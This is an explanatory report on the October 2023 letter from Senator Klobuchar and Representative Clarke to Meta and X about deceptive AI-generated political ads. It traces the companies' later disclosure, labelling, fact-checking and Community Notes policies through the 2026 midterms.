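# The Klobuchar–Clarke letter to Meta and X on AI-generated political ads (October 2023)

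## What the October 2023 letter asked and why it was sent

On 5 October 2023 two Democrats in the US Congress, Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, wrote to the heads of Meta and X, Mark Zuckerberg and Linda Yaccarino, about AI-generated content in political ads. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and X was formerly called Twitter. The lawmakers asked what each company was doing about such content when it was deceptive and requested answers by 27 October. The next presidential election was thirteen months away. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2023) announced the letter the same day, and Vote Smart, an archive of politicians' public statements, has the text.

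A political ad here means a paid ad about a candidate or an election. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio clip, made or altered by AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. People in 2023 often used "disclosure", "label" and "disclaimer" interchangeably, but this report distinguishes them. Disclosure means the advertiser tells the platform, when submitting an ad, that it contains AI-made or altered material. A label is the notice the platform then shows to people who see the ad. A disclaimer is a statement inside the ad itself, like the line about who paid for it that election law already requires. A platform can require disclosure without showing a label, and an ad can carry a disclaimer even if the advertiser disclosed nothing to the platform.

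### The senders and their powers

Klobuchar chaired the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, which oversees federal elections. She had presided over a hearing on AI and elections eight days before the letter (O'Brien, *Amy Klobuchar just put Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on notice*, Associated Press, 2023). Clarke had introduced a House bill on 2 May 2023 to require a disclaimer on political ads with AI-made images or video. She expected 2024 to be the first US election cycle in which campaigns and parties used such content in their ads (*House Democrat introduces legislation to combat AI in political ads*, Washington Examiner, 2023). Klobuchar introduced the Senate version on 15 May with two colleagues (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Klobuchar, Booker Push to Regulate AI-Generated Content in Political Ads*, 2023). Congress had passed neither bill by October, so the two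 lawmakers were asking the companies about steps that federal law did not yet require.

The letter could not compel Meta or X to answer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), only committees have the power to issue subpoenas, and individual members may only seek voluntary cooperation. A federal appeals court took the same view in 1978, in a passage quoted in a Justice Department opinion. As a committee chair, Klobuchar was closer to that power than most members, but most Senate committees require the chair to get the consent of the ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee, before issuing a subpoena. The letter also cites no committee's authority.

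Meta and X were therefore free to ignore the letter. The little pressure they faced came from publicity and from one sender's power to call hearings. Klobuchar had sent a similar letter in June 2023, when she and two other senators wrote to Meta, Alphabet and Twitter about cuts to the staff who counter misinformation. The Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026) announced another such appeal to Zuckerberg in August 2026.

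### The fakes of 2023 and Google's rule

The letter refers to deceptive AI-generated content already appearing in political ads but gives no examples. The Associated Press mentioned three in its coverage that day.

In April 2023, after President Joe Biden announced that he would run again, the Republican National Committee released a 30-second ad imagining his second term. Michigan Public's *AI-generated deepfakes are moving fast. Policymakers can't keep up* (2023) described a series of invented crises in the ad, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the shutdown of San Francisco, illustrated with fake images and news reports. The ad already carried the disclaimer "Built entirely with AI imagery" in small, faintly visible type in the top left corner, according to Deseret News' *Republicans responded to Biden's announcement with an AI-generated ad*.

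In June, Florida governor Ron DeSantis's campaign posted a video on Twitter attacking Donald Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination, for supporting the infectious disease expert Anthony Fauci. A collage in the video combined three real photographs of Trump and Fauci with three fakes of them embracing. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, called the mixture "particularly sneaky" in Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023), because the real pictures could make the fakes more believable. When Trump's supporters demanded that the "ads" come down, a person familiar with the DeSantis operation replied that the video was a social media post, not an ad.

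The remaining example was an older video, which spread in February 2023 and appeared to show Senator Elizabeth Warren arguing on television that letting Republicans vote could threaten the integrity of an election. In *Sen. Elizabeth Warren didn't say Republicans shouldn't vote*, O'Rourke (2023) traced it to an MSNBC interview from December 2022 in which Warren made no such remark. According to Newsweek's *Deepfake Video Shows Elizabeth Warren Saying Republicans Shouldn't Vote* (2023), the fake drew about 189,000 views on Twitter in a week. Twitter labelled it as altered audio, and many users recognized it as fake, though some appeared to believe it.

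Of these cases, only the Republican committee's video was presented as an ad, and it already had a faint disclaimer. The Warren fake, which showed a politician saying things she had not said, spread through ordinary posts that a rule on ads would not cover. It was also unclear whether the fake had affected voters. At Klobuchar's September hearing, Ari Cohn, an attorney at the think tank TechFreedom, told senators that the deepfakes seen so far had attracted scrutiny and ridicule and had done little to mislead anyone. The case for the letter rested mostly on what AI tools might do in 2024, since nobody had shown that they had changed votes in 2023.

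By then Google had announced, in *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023), that from mid-November verified election advertisers would have to state prominently when an ad contained synthetic content that falsely depicted real or realistic-looking people or events. The rule covered images, video and audio, and applied wherever Google required election advertisers to verify themselves, including the United States. Google's examples included an ad that makes a person appear to say or do something they did not, and an ad that realistically portrays an event that never took place. The second example fits much of the Republican committee's video. Google exempted edits that made no difference to the ad's claims, such as cropping, colour correction or red-eye removal.

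Google called this requirement "disclosure", but it was a disclaimer requirement as defined above, because the notice had to be clear and conspicuous to people who saw the ad. In a statement published in her office's *Klobuchar leads legislation to regulate AI in political ads*, Klobuchar welcomed it as a step in the right direction but added that "we can't solely rely on voluntary commitments". The October letter cites Google's announcement, which raised the obvious question of why Meta and X had not done the same.

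### What Meta's and X's rules covered on the day

Meta had no rule specific to AI in political ads. O'Brien pointed to a general policy restricting "faked, manipulated or transformed" audio and imagery, but the rule under which Meta removed deepfakes was narrower than that phrase suggests. The terms appear in the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta removed a manipulated video only if all of these held:

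- someone had made or altered it with AI;
- it showed a person saying words they had not said;
- it was likely to mislead an average viewer.

The Warren fake plausibly met that test. The images of Trump embracing Fauci and the Republican committee's scenes of disorder did not, because they showed invented events without attributing false words to anyone. The Board judged the rule's scope "too narrow to meet any conceivable objective". Meta, in its *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), agreed that the approach was too narrow and said it dated from 2020, when realistic AI-made content was rare and the main worry was video.

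In August 2023, two months before the letter, X announced that it would allow political ads again, starting in the United States. It would ban the promotion of false or misleading content, screen the groups and campaigns that wanted to advertise, and open a transparency center where anyone could review promoted political posts. Users would also be able to add context to these posts through Community Notes, which appear only if users who usually disagree with each other rate them helpful. In the announcement, X did not mention AI or require advertisers to disclose its use, though it did have a general policy on synthetic and manipulated media.

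In its August announcement, X also promised to expand its elections team, but it cut the team about a week before the letter. The Independent reported that about half the team was gone, including its head, and that perhaps six people remained. Elon Musk, X's owner, confirmed the cuts and accused the team of "undermining election integrity".

### The six groups of questions

Klobuchar and Clarke first asked whether the company had a policy requiring political advertisers to disclose AI-generated content and, if not, whether it intended to create one and by what date. Google's announcement is a fair guide to what a full answer would have covered: who must disclose, what content triggers the duty, which edits are exempt and when the rule starts. A full answer would also have included the penalty for failing to disclose, which Google's announcement does not give. Judging by the rules then in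 force, Meta would have had to answer that it had no such policy, and X had not announced one.

They then turned from advertisers to viewers, asking what each company did to educate users about AI-generated content in political ads and, if it did nothing, why. A complete reply would have given the wording and position of any label and the number of ads that had carried it. Each company could also have cited a broader measure, though neither measure was designed for AI in ads. Meta placed a warning screen over posts that independent fact-checkers had rated "altered". X had Community Notes, and estimated that a note made readers about 30% less likely, on average, to agree with what the post claimed.

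A disclosure rule depends on advertisers telling the truth. Klobuchar and Clarke next asked what measures each company had in place to verify images, video and audio in political ads and to stop deceptive AI-generated content from spreading before and during the 2024 elections. Useful details would have included whether the company checked ads before they ran or only after a complaint, what detection tools it used, and how often those tools were wrong. The companies could not honestly have promised much. Michigan Public had reported in April that detectors missed some fakes and needed constant updating, and that the industry had no universal standard for identifying AI-made media.

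In the question about coordinated use, the lawmakers asked how each company detected and prevented organised efforts to manipulate public opinion or suppress turnout with AI-generated content. Such efforts can involve networks of accounts that never buy an ad, so the question went beyond advertising. A full answer would have given the number of such networks the company had found, how many of them used AI, and how many staff worked on the problem. Meta's rule against interference with voting covered false information about the voting process but not about candidates or issues. X would have had to explain how it planned to do this work with half its former team.

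The letter asks whether the companies had worked with external organisations, fact-checkers or government agencies against AI-generated disinformation in political ads, and what they had done to limit its effects on elections. A useful answer needed to go beyond naming partners and explain what the companies did with their findings, and for which advertisers. Meta's fact-checkers could rate an image, video or audio clip as altered, after which Meta ranked it lower in users' feeds. But the programme did not apply to statements by politicians, in or out of election season, which left a large gap if the concern was what candidates put in their ads. Musk held that Community Notes was the better way to check facts.

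The last group of questions was about the tools that candidates, campaigns, fact-checkers, researchers and others had for reporting misleading AI-generated political ads. A full answer would presumably name the channel, the usual time to a decision, and the number of complaints received and upheld. The timing was awkward for X. Cyprus Mail's *Musk's X disabled feature for reporting electoral misinformation* (2023) had reported on 27 September that X had just removed the option, everywhere except the European Union, to report a post as misleading about politics.

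X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2024), a later legal filing, gives some idea of the figures X could have supplied. For October to December 2023, it lists 2,659 labels and 4 removals under X's policy on synthetic and manipulated media. It also states that users could not report breaches of that policy or of X's policy on election integrity. The figures do not separate ads from ordinary posts, or video from images, so they would have answered only part of what the lawmakers asked. Meta did accept reports from users, but in the Oversight Board's case about an altered video of Biden, its system automatically closed a user's report, and a human reviewer looked at the video only after the user appealed.

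The companies had 22 days to reply. On the day of the letter, Klobuchar told the Associated Press that the disclaimer required by her and Clarke's bill was "like the bare minimum". She hoped that the platforms would "do it on their own while we work on the standard", and argued that the technology was clearly no obstacle. In a fuller version of the story, O'Brien added that Clarke shared this hope, and that quick legislation was even less likely because the House of Representatives then had no elected speaker. Neither Meta nor X responded to the AP's requests for comment that day.

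## What Meta did: its disclosure rule for AI in political ads

No written reply from Meta to the letter is public, though Klobuchar and Clarke may have received one and not released it. On 25 October 2023, two days before their deadline, Meta (2023) replied to a September letter from Senator Ed Markey about AI chatbots, and Markey put that reply on his website. Meta changed its advertising rules twice in the fortnight after Klobuchar and Clarke's deadline.

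On 6 November Meta barred political advertisers from using its generative AI tools for making ads, which it had begun rolling out a month earlier. The tools could create several backgrounds and versions of an ad's text, and resize images and video. According to The Hill's *Political advertisers banned from using Meta’s generative AI tools*, the ban also covered ads about social issues, housing, employment, credit, health, pharmaceuticals and financial services. Meta said the ban would help it understand the risks and build safeguards. Reuters' *Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ads tools* first reported the ban, and added that Meta's advertising standards had no rules specifically on AI.

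The next day, Klobuchar called the ban "a step in the right direction" but said that "we can't rely on voluntary commitments alone". She had said much the same of Google's rule in September. Meta had not yet announced its disclosure rule when she commented on the ban.

The bar left political advertisers free to use anyone else's AI tools. Meta addressed this on 8 November by announcing its disclosure rule in *Helping People Understand When AI Or Digital Methods Are Used* (2023). The same day, Meta vice president Neil Potts described the rule to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings on AI policy launched by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer (*Statement of Neil Potts*, 2023). From 9 January 2024, advertisers could update ads that were already running, and the rule took effect on 11 January.

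### What Potts answered

Potts did not mention the letter, but he addressed many of the same issues. He fully answered only the first of its six groups of questions, on whether and when Meta would require disclosure. The requirement would begin in the new year.

To educate users, Potts said, Meta would add information to an ad once the advertiser had made the disclosure, and would warn people who saw or tried to share content rated false or altered. He did not give the label's wording or any figures. On verifying images, video and audio, he pointed mainly to the nearly 100 fact-checking organisations that worked with Meta in more than 60 languages. Meta did not allow ads containing material they had debunked, and a separate system picked out posts likely to go viral for staff to review. Potts did not say whether anyone checked political ads for AI before they ran.

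On coordinated manipulation, Potts answered that Meta removed networks of fake accounts whether or not they used AI, but he did not say how many had used it. The outside partners he named were the fact-checkers; the Partnership on AI, through which companies were working on watermarks and common labelling standards; and Reuters, which ran a course with Meta to help newsrooms spot deepfakes. He named no government agency that helped Meta find fakes in ads. He said anyone could report an ad through the ordinary tools, but he described no channel for campaigns or researchers and gave no count of reports received or upheld.

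### How the rule works

The rule applies to ads about social issues, elections or politics on Facebook and Instagram, a wider group than the political ads the lawmakers had asked about. These include ads by or about candidates, parties and political action committees, ads about referendums, and ads urging people to vote. Advertisers must already be authorised to run such ads and must name who paid for them.

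An ad of this kind needs disclosure only if it contains a photorealistic image or video, or realistic-sounding audio. A cartoon does not count, and neither does text, even if a chatbot wrote every word. Under the 2023 wording, the advertiser also had to have created or altered the material digitally so that it showed one of these:

- a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do;
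- a realistic-looking person who does not exist, a realistic-looking event that did not happen, or altered footage of an event that did;
- a realistic version of an event that allegedly took place, where the material is not a true recording of it.

Under this rule, all three 2023 examples the Associated Press mentioned would have needed disclosure if run as ads. Meta's existing rule on removing manipulated video covered, at most, the Warren fake.

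Advertisers do not have to disclose edits that are immaterial to the ad's claim. Meta gave resizing, cropping, colour correction and sharpening as examples, but advertisers must disclose even these if they change what the ad asserts. Cropping a photograph to remove the person a candidate was talking to could therefore require disclosure. The advertiser initially decides whether an edit is material.

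The advertiser makes the disclosure while setting up the ad. Meta then adds a label and records the information in its Ad Library, a public archive that keeps political and social issue ads for seven years. Klepper (2023), in *To help 2024 voters, Meta says it will begin labeling political ads*, reported that users would see the label when they clicked on an ad, so someone who scrolled past might miss it.

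If Meta finds that an advertiser failed to make a required disclosure, it rejects the ad, and repeated failures "may result in penalties". The Hill's *Campaigns are using AI* pointed out in November 2023 that Meta had not said what the penalties were or how many failures would lead to them. In the same article, Kyle Morse of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, called Meta's and Google's policies "nothing more than press releases". Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought enforcement mattered less at that stage than having rules at all.

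The rule allows an ad to contain a deepfake if the advertiser discloses it and the ad doesn't break another policy. In 2023 the most relevant of these other policies was the one on fact-checking, under which Meta refused any ad that its partners had rated false, altered, partly false or missing context. That policy did not cover statements by politicians.

### Relying on the advertiser's word

Meta's 2023 rule depended on advertisers disclosing honestly. Potts conceded in his statement that platforms could not automatically distinguish photorealistic AI-generated material from real material, especially when skilled adversaries had made it. A user, fact-checker or Meta reviewer could still catch an undisclosed fake, but someone had to notice something wrong, and many voters might have seen the ad by then.

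As a result, the rule works best for the ads least likely to mislead voters. A campaign that uses AI for an obvious joke or a stock crowd scene loses little by disclosing it, but disclosing a fabricated confession would defeat the purpose of the ad. If Meta catches a campaign that hides such a fake, the only certain penalty for a first offence is losing the ad. Meta also blocks new political ads in the final week of a US campaign, arguing that opponents may not have time to contest new claims. This limits last-minute fakes, but an ad that has already been shown at least once can keep running.

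### The 2026 rewrite

Meta's policy page, *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, has a change log with earlier versions of the text. The three depictions are the same in all of those versions, but where the rule matters and which tools trigger it have changed.

Meta announced that the rule would apply worldwide. It later stopped accepting political and social issue ads in the European Union, then made an exception for election authorities giving voting information, so the rule now applies to very few ads there.

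The more important revision narrowed the rule according to how the material was made. The older text covered anything "digitally created or altered", which Meta clarified in January 2024 to mean "by AI or other methods". The current text covers only material that the advertiser created or edited using third-party generative AI tools. The same revision also added a paragraph about automated detection starting on 1 June 2026. The log includes no reason for the narrower wording.

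Read literally, the new wording no longer covers edits made without AI. Suppose a campaign splices two real clips by hand so that an opponent seems to admit to a crime. In 2024 the campaign had to disclose the edit. Under the new wording it would not, although viewers would be just as misled. Meta's old policy on manipulated video also applied only to AI-made fakes, and the Oversight Board had called its scope too narrow.

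The word "third-party" also excludes the output of Meta's own tools. How much this matters depends on whether Meta still bars political advertisers from using those tools, as it did in 2023, because barred advertisers would have no such output to disclose. The bar was still in place when Meta later opened its tools to more advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *Meta is expanding access to AI-generated creative tools*. It is unclear whether the bar remains, since Meta (2026) did not mention it when describing its policies for the midterms. Meta also described the disclosure duty more loosely there, as applying when advertisers use AI "in certain cases", and did not distinguish between its own tools and other companies'.

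If Meta has lifted the bar, viewers must rely on its own labelling. Pavón (2025), in *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*, described this labelling for ads in general. When an advertiser used Meta's tools to create or significantly edit an image or video, Meta labelled the ad automatically. If the result included a photorealistic AI-generated human, the label appeared next to the word "Sponsored" at the top of the ad. Otherwise, it could appear there or behind the three-dot menu in the corner. Minor edits got no label.

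In June 2026 Meta began moving these labels to a new screen called "About this ad", which users open from the three-dot menu. According to a Meta help page from that summer, the "AI info" label appears on that screen and will "sometimes" also appear next to "Sponsored". The page also says that not every ad made with Meta's tools will carry the label while the rollout continues.

The same screen shows the results of the new automated detection. Pavón wrote that Meta would use "industry-standard signals" to find ads made with other companies' AI tools. In *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads*, Hutchinson (2026) quoted Meta naming Photoshop and Dall-E among those tools. For ordinary posts, Meta already used signals such as C2PA, a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file.

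This kind of detection relies on marks that the software left in the file and can't tell from the picture itself whether the scene is real, so it only partly solves the problem Potts described. It will probably label an image that an advertiser exports from a mainstream AI tool and uploads unchanged, but it may well miss one if the tool leaves no mark or the advertiser removes it.

The label is also less informative than the rule behind it. "AI info" means that an AI tool had some part in the ad, which could be anything from a new background to an invented speech. The label is hard to find because it is in a menu that viewers would open only if they already suspected something. Meta tells advertisers that they don't need to do anything when its system detects AI. It does not say in its policy whether a detection also counts as proof that the advertiser failed to make a required disclosure,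 though that would be the obvious way to use the technology for enforcement.

### Whether advertisers comply

There is no public statistic on how many advertisers obey the rule. Calculating one would require knowing how many ads met the rule's conditions and for what share of them the buyers made the required disclosure, and the Ad Library makes even that share hard to find.

The closest attempt came from New York University researchers who worked with the American Association of Political Consultants to build an archive of AI use in the 2024 elections. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) described searching Meta's and Google's ad archives by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created". They had tried exporting the ads and searching for keywords, but the exported data did not include the AI labels. They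 collected 71 examples from all sources, including social media posts, a robocall and a voter pamphlet.

Some of the 71 were video ads on Meta's platforms in which state and county campaigns had disclosed their use of digital tools, so at least a few advertisers complied. The count cannot show how many did not, because a hand search for labels finds only labeled ads and few consultants sent in their own material. To address this, Babwah Brennen and colleagues proposed adding a yes-or-no field to the downloadable data stating whether an ad used synthetic content.

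In a much larger study, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran AI detectors on text and images from the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 US candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns that used it often did not disclose it. This is some reason to doubt that campaigns disclose AI use voluntarily. But the study did not cover paid ads, including those on Meta, and much of its material was text, which Meta's rule leaves out. Detectors also make mistakes.

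There is stronger evidence that Meta has trouble keeping deceptive political ads in general off its platforms. In October 2025 a Democrat and a Republican in the House wrote to Zuckerberg about fraudulent ads that used political deepfakes to take people's money or personal information. Dingell and Pfluger (2025) cited an investigation that found that advertisers engaged in deceptive or fraudulent practices had bought nearly 150,000 ads on Meta's platforms over seven years, for almost $49 million. Most of that period came before the disclosure rule, and the total does not show how many of the ads used AI.

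### The safeguards Meta withdrew

In November 2023 Potts called Meta's other measures "so critical" because they worked whether or not anyone could tell that AI was involved. In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending the most important of these measures, its fact-checking programme, in the United States and replacing it with Community Notes. It kept fact-checking partnerships in other countries. The change removed the outside reviewers whose ratings could stop an American political ad from running, including an undisclosed deepfake.

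Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat whose district includes Meta's headquarters, wrote to Zuckerberg about this on 17 August 2026, and eighteen other members of Congress signed the letter (Office of Kevin Mullin, *Meta Election Integrity Letter 8.17.26*, 2026). They objected that notes let the underlying content spread, whereas Meta used to remove or demote content that fact-checkers or its filters had flagged. They also criticised cuts to automated enforcement, which Zuckerberg had said would mean catching "less bad stuff", and objected to Meta's reported consideration of automating up to 90% of its internal reviews of privacy and integrity risks.

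The fourth of their nine questions is whether Meta requires advertisers to disclose AI-made sound or images that would mislead a user. Klobuchar and Clarke had asked nearly the same thing in 2023, and by 2026 the answer had been public for more than two years. The lawmakers may have wanted Meta to confirm the rule, or they may not have known about it. Other questions were about matters Meta had not made public, such as how the budget and staff for its election teams compared with those in 2020 and 2024.

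Klobuchar and Clarke also asked about deepfakes in ordinary posts, which the ad rule does not cover. Meta requires users to disclose digitally created or altered photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio in those posts, though its description of this requirement does not mention still images.

Mullin and his colleagues asked for answers by 18 September. Jackson (2026) reported in *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta’s Content Moderation ‘Inadequate’ Ahead of 2026 Midterms* that Meta did not respond when the broadcaster KQED asked for comment, and no later reply is public. On 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* that senior Democrats were pressing social media companies and AI developers for stronger safeguards against deceptive AI content and false voting information.

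### Did the 2023 letter cause the rule?

On 5 October 2023, when Meta had no disclosure rule for AI in political ads, Klobuchar and Clarke asked whether it would create one and by when. Meta announced a rule 34 days later and said when it would start. The timing suggests that the letter may have prompted the rule, but does not prove it.

But Meta was under pressure from several directions that autumn. Google, its main rival in online advertising, had announced its own rule in September. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, was considering a petition from Public Citizen for rules on deepfakes in political ads, and Fortune (2023) reported that public comments would close on 16 October. President Biden issued an executive order on AI at the end of that month. On 7 November Microsoft announced a tool for watermarking campaign material. Meta announced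 its rule the next day, when a House hearing on deepfakes was taking place and Potts was due to appear before the Senate forum.

The wording of Meta's rule suggests that Google influenced it more than the letter did. Klobuchar and Clarke used the term "AI-generated content" without defining it. Meta's rule covered realistic-looking people and events, as well as people shown saying or doing things they had not said or done, and it exempted edits such as cropping and colour correction. Google's September announcement had all of these features. Meta may have arrived at them independently, but nothing in the letter would have led it to them.

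Observers at the time tended to attribute Meta's rule to general pressure rather than to a single cause. Jessica Furst Johnson, a lawyer for the Republican Governors Association, told The Hill that the companies "probably feel the pressure to do something" in the absence of federal rules, and that disclosure was a sensible middle ground for them. Social Media Today described Meta as preparing for an expected surge of AI-made ads before the election.

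Neither Potts nor Meta's announcement mentioned the letter, and Meta has not said when it began work on the rule. If that work began before October, the letter could at most have affected the timing. The letter probably added to the pressure on Meta, but the public record does not show that Meta would have acted differently without it.

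## How X answered and what its rules say about AI in political ads

No written reply from X to the October 2023 letter is public, though X, like Meta, may have answered privately. The closest substitute is a June 2024 letter from X's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada (Fernández, 2024). Fernández was replying to Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner had asked the signatories of the Munich tech accord what they were doing about election deepfakes. The accord is a voluntary agreement that X, Meta and other technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, promising to counter deceptive AI-generated content in that year's elections.

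### What X told Senator Warner

Fernández did not mention Klobuchar and Clarke or address their first question, whether X required political advertisers to disclose AI-generated content. He wrote only that X was working on features to let users label their own content as AI-generated and exploring ways to detect such content on its own.

When explaining how X educated viewers, he pointed mainly to Community Notes. He wrote that X also put visible labels on manipulated media that a credible source had debunked, but he did not say how many labels it had applied. On verification, he listed the criteria X's enforcement team applied to suspected fakes. He did not say how the team found them or whether anyone checked ads before they ran.

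Asked about coordinated manipulation, he said that X banned using multiple, fake or automated accounts to distort conversations, and routinely removed offenders. The ban also covered accounts that used a computer-generated face to pose as a nonexistent person. He did not say how many networks X had found or give staff numbers, although X had cut its elections team by about half the previous autumn.

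Fernández was most specific about outside partners. He said X had held webinars for state election officials, was joining local officials in practice exercises, and was giving state attorneys general access to its portal for reporting illegal content. He did not name any fact-checking organisation. State election regulators would get a direct way to report problems to X, and anyone could report an account for impersonation. He did not describe a way for a campaign to report a deepfake in an opponent's ad.

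Three months later, Klobuchar and Warner wrote to the heads of X, Meta and three other companies, urging them to do more about election misinformation, according to Klobuchar's office.

### Who answers for a political ad

Fernández left the question open, but X's *Political Content* policy, as it stood in July 2026, does not require advertisers to disclose AI-generated material. Neither the policy nor the accompanying FAQs and terms mention AI. X does bar false or misleading content in political ads. Its examples are false information about how to vote, and falsehoods meant to intimidate voters or undermine confidence in an election. A deepfake of a candidate could break that rule, but advertisers can use AI-made material that does not mislead without disclosing it.

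Advertisers need X's approval, called certification, only for "political campaigning ads", which advocate for or against a candidate, party, ballot measure or piece of legislation, appeal for votes or money, or come from a registered political action committee. For ads shown in the United States, the buyer must be a citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation based there. According to X's *Political content FAQs*, certification takes roughly one to three business days, and ads that mention politics without advocating anything do not need it. So an advertiser could apparently run a fake clip of a senator without certification if the ad presented it as news and made no appeal to voters.

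Certification concerns who the advertiser is, and X does not describe it as a check on the images or sound in each ad. The public can request information from X about US campaigning ads through an online form, but X does not promise that the information will show whether an ad used AI.

Under X's *Political Ad Advertising Terms and Conditions*, advertisers guarantee that their ads comply with every applicable law on disclosures, disclaimers and labelling. They accept sole responsibility for checking this and agree to cover X against claims arising from the ads. So if a state requires a disclaimer on AI-made political ads, X expects the advertiser to know about it and add it. Meta asks for disclosure even where no state requires it.

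### A test of deception

X's main rule on fakes applies to ordinary posts as well as ads, and it looks at what the material does to viewers rather than how someone made it. As Fernández set it out, X prohibits media that meets both of these conditions:

- someone has significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated or fabricated it, or has shared it deceptively or with false context;
- it is likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm.

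Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) contained the same test six months before the lawmakers wrote, so the test was not a response to their letter. In April 2025 X merged that policy into a broader one, *Authenticity* (2025), which gives fabricated depictions of real people, "especially through use of algorithms or broader artificial intelligence", as one example of manipulated media. X Corp. told California that the merger had not removed or changed any policy language, but the new text does not include the 2023 statement that X may label misleading media.

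Under this test, genuine footage with a false caption can break the rule, while an AI-made fake shared openly as a joke does not. The Republican committee's 2023 video would probably have passed because it carried a faint disclaimer. The DeSantis campaign's fake pictures of Trump embracing Fauci are harder to judge, because mixing them with real photographs looks deceptive, but X would also have had to decide that they were likely to cause widespread confusion or serious harm.

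The case for X's approach is that it targets what harms voters. It covers a fake confession spliced together by hand, which Meta's 2026 wording leaves out, and it doesn't burden a campaign that uses AI for a harmless crowd scene. But someone has to judge whether the material is deceptive and how much confusion it will cause, often in the middle of a political fight. X concedes that it may not act when it cannot reliably tell whether media is misleading. If X doesn't act on an ad, viewers learn nothing about how the advertiser made it.

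A rule about how the material was made needs less of that judgement. The advertiser knows before the ad runs whether AI was used, and the answer is the same whichever party is paying. Viewers can then decide what to make of the ad. The drawbacks are that harmless ads get labels, fakes made without AI go unlabelled, and the platform has to trust the advertiser. Meta's rule labels fewer harmless ads because it also takes into account what the material depicts.

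X could keep its ban on deceptive media and also ask advertisers whether they had used AI, much as Meta combined a disclosure rule with a separate policy on removing manipulated video. Fernández did not tell Warner why X did not do both.

### Community Notes as the main safeguard

X has no disclosure rule, so it depends heavily on its users to spot deceptive ads. Community Notes can appear on ads as well as ordinary posts, but only if opposing raters agree on the note. X does not remove a post or show it to fewer people just because it has a note.

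Experienced contributors can also write a note about an image rather than a single post. X then shows that note on every post its system recognises as containing the same image, so contributors don't have to write a new correction each time a fake is reused. When Fernández wrote, the matching worked only for posts with a single image, and X was still extending it to video.

The figures he gave Warner are X's own. About 3,500 notes on images or other media were showing on more than 331,000 posts, and people had seen them more than 1.1 billion times. X had shown more than 37,000 notes of all kinds in 2023 and another 29,000 in the first four months of 2024. Early in the Israel–Hamas war, the median note appeared five hours after the post, not counting media notes, which appear instantly on matching posts. These figures don't separate ads from other posts, or AI-made fakes from other errors.

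An independent study in *Nature Communications*, described in EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026), examined 237,180 sets of reposts from October 2022 to June 2024. Displaying a note cut a post's later spread by 61.2% on average, but the effect was smaller for political material and for high-profile accounts. The researchers estimated a smaller overall reduction in engagement, 14.9%, because much of a post's spread happens before a note arrives or without one.

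The more serious weakness in elections is that many notes never appear. Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, sampled 283 misleading posts about US elections. Fortune (2024) reported that X had failed to display accurate notes on 209 of them, or 74%. In June 2026, a false claim spread that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. According to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, users wrote fifty notes about it, but none appeared because raters could not agree even on facts they could check. Requiring agreement protects against one-sided notes, but it fails when belief in a claim follows party lines, as it often does with election claims.

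NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a similar result two weeks before the 2026 midterms. It checked whether posts on X that spread false claims about the elections carried a note. Only 13 did, and 93.1% of the falsehoods went unflagged, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard described this figure as a share of false claims, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) described it as a share of sampled posts. The arithmetic supports IBTimes UK's description, because 13 posts would be 6.9% of a sample of about 188, and the sample covered only 27 claims. Posts spreading 23 of those claims went unflagged. Musk had promoted at least four of the claims, without a note on any of them.

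Press accounts do not explain how NewsGuard chose the posts, so the percentage may not hold for election falsehoods on X in general. The analysis also did not test AI in ads. One of the false claims was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Still, a note on a deepfake in an attack ad would need the same agreement between opposing raters, and they might have only a few days to reach it.

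X has tried to speed up Community Notes with AI. In late 2025 it began allowing AI accounts to write notes, which human volunteers still rate, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that by October 2026 the six AI writers that dominated the programme belonged to X, although Fernández had told Warner that X did not write notes.

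### Automated labels

X has also moved towards applying its own labels to AI content. In November 2025 users noticed a "manipulated media" tag beneath some doctored posts, according to MEXC's *X introduces new 'manipulated media' label to flag doctored images and videos* (2025). On 10 November 2026, X's head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples of more detailed labels at a conference in New York. Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026) reports that these would tell users whether a post involved AI and how its author had used it. An automated system would apply the labels, and creators could dispute its decisions. X would use those disputes to improve the system.

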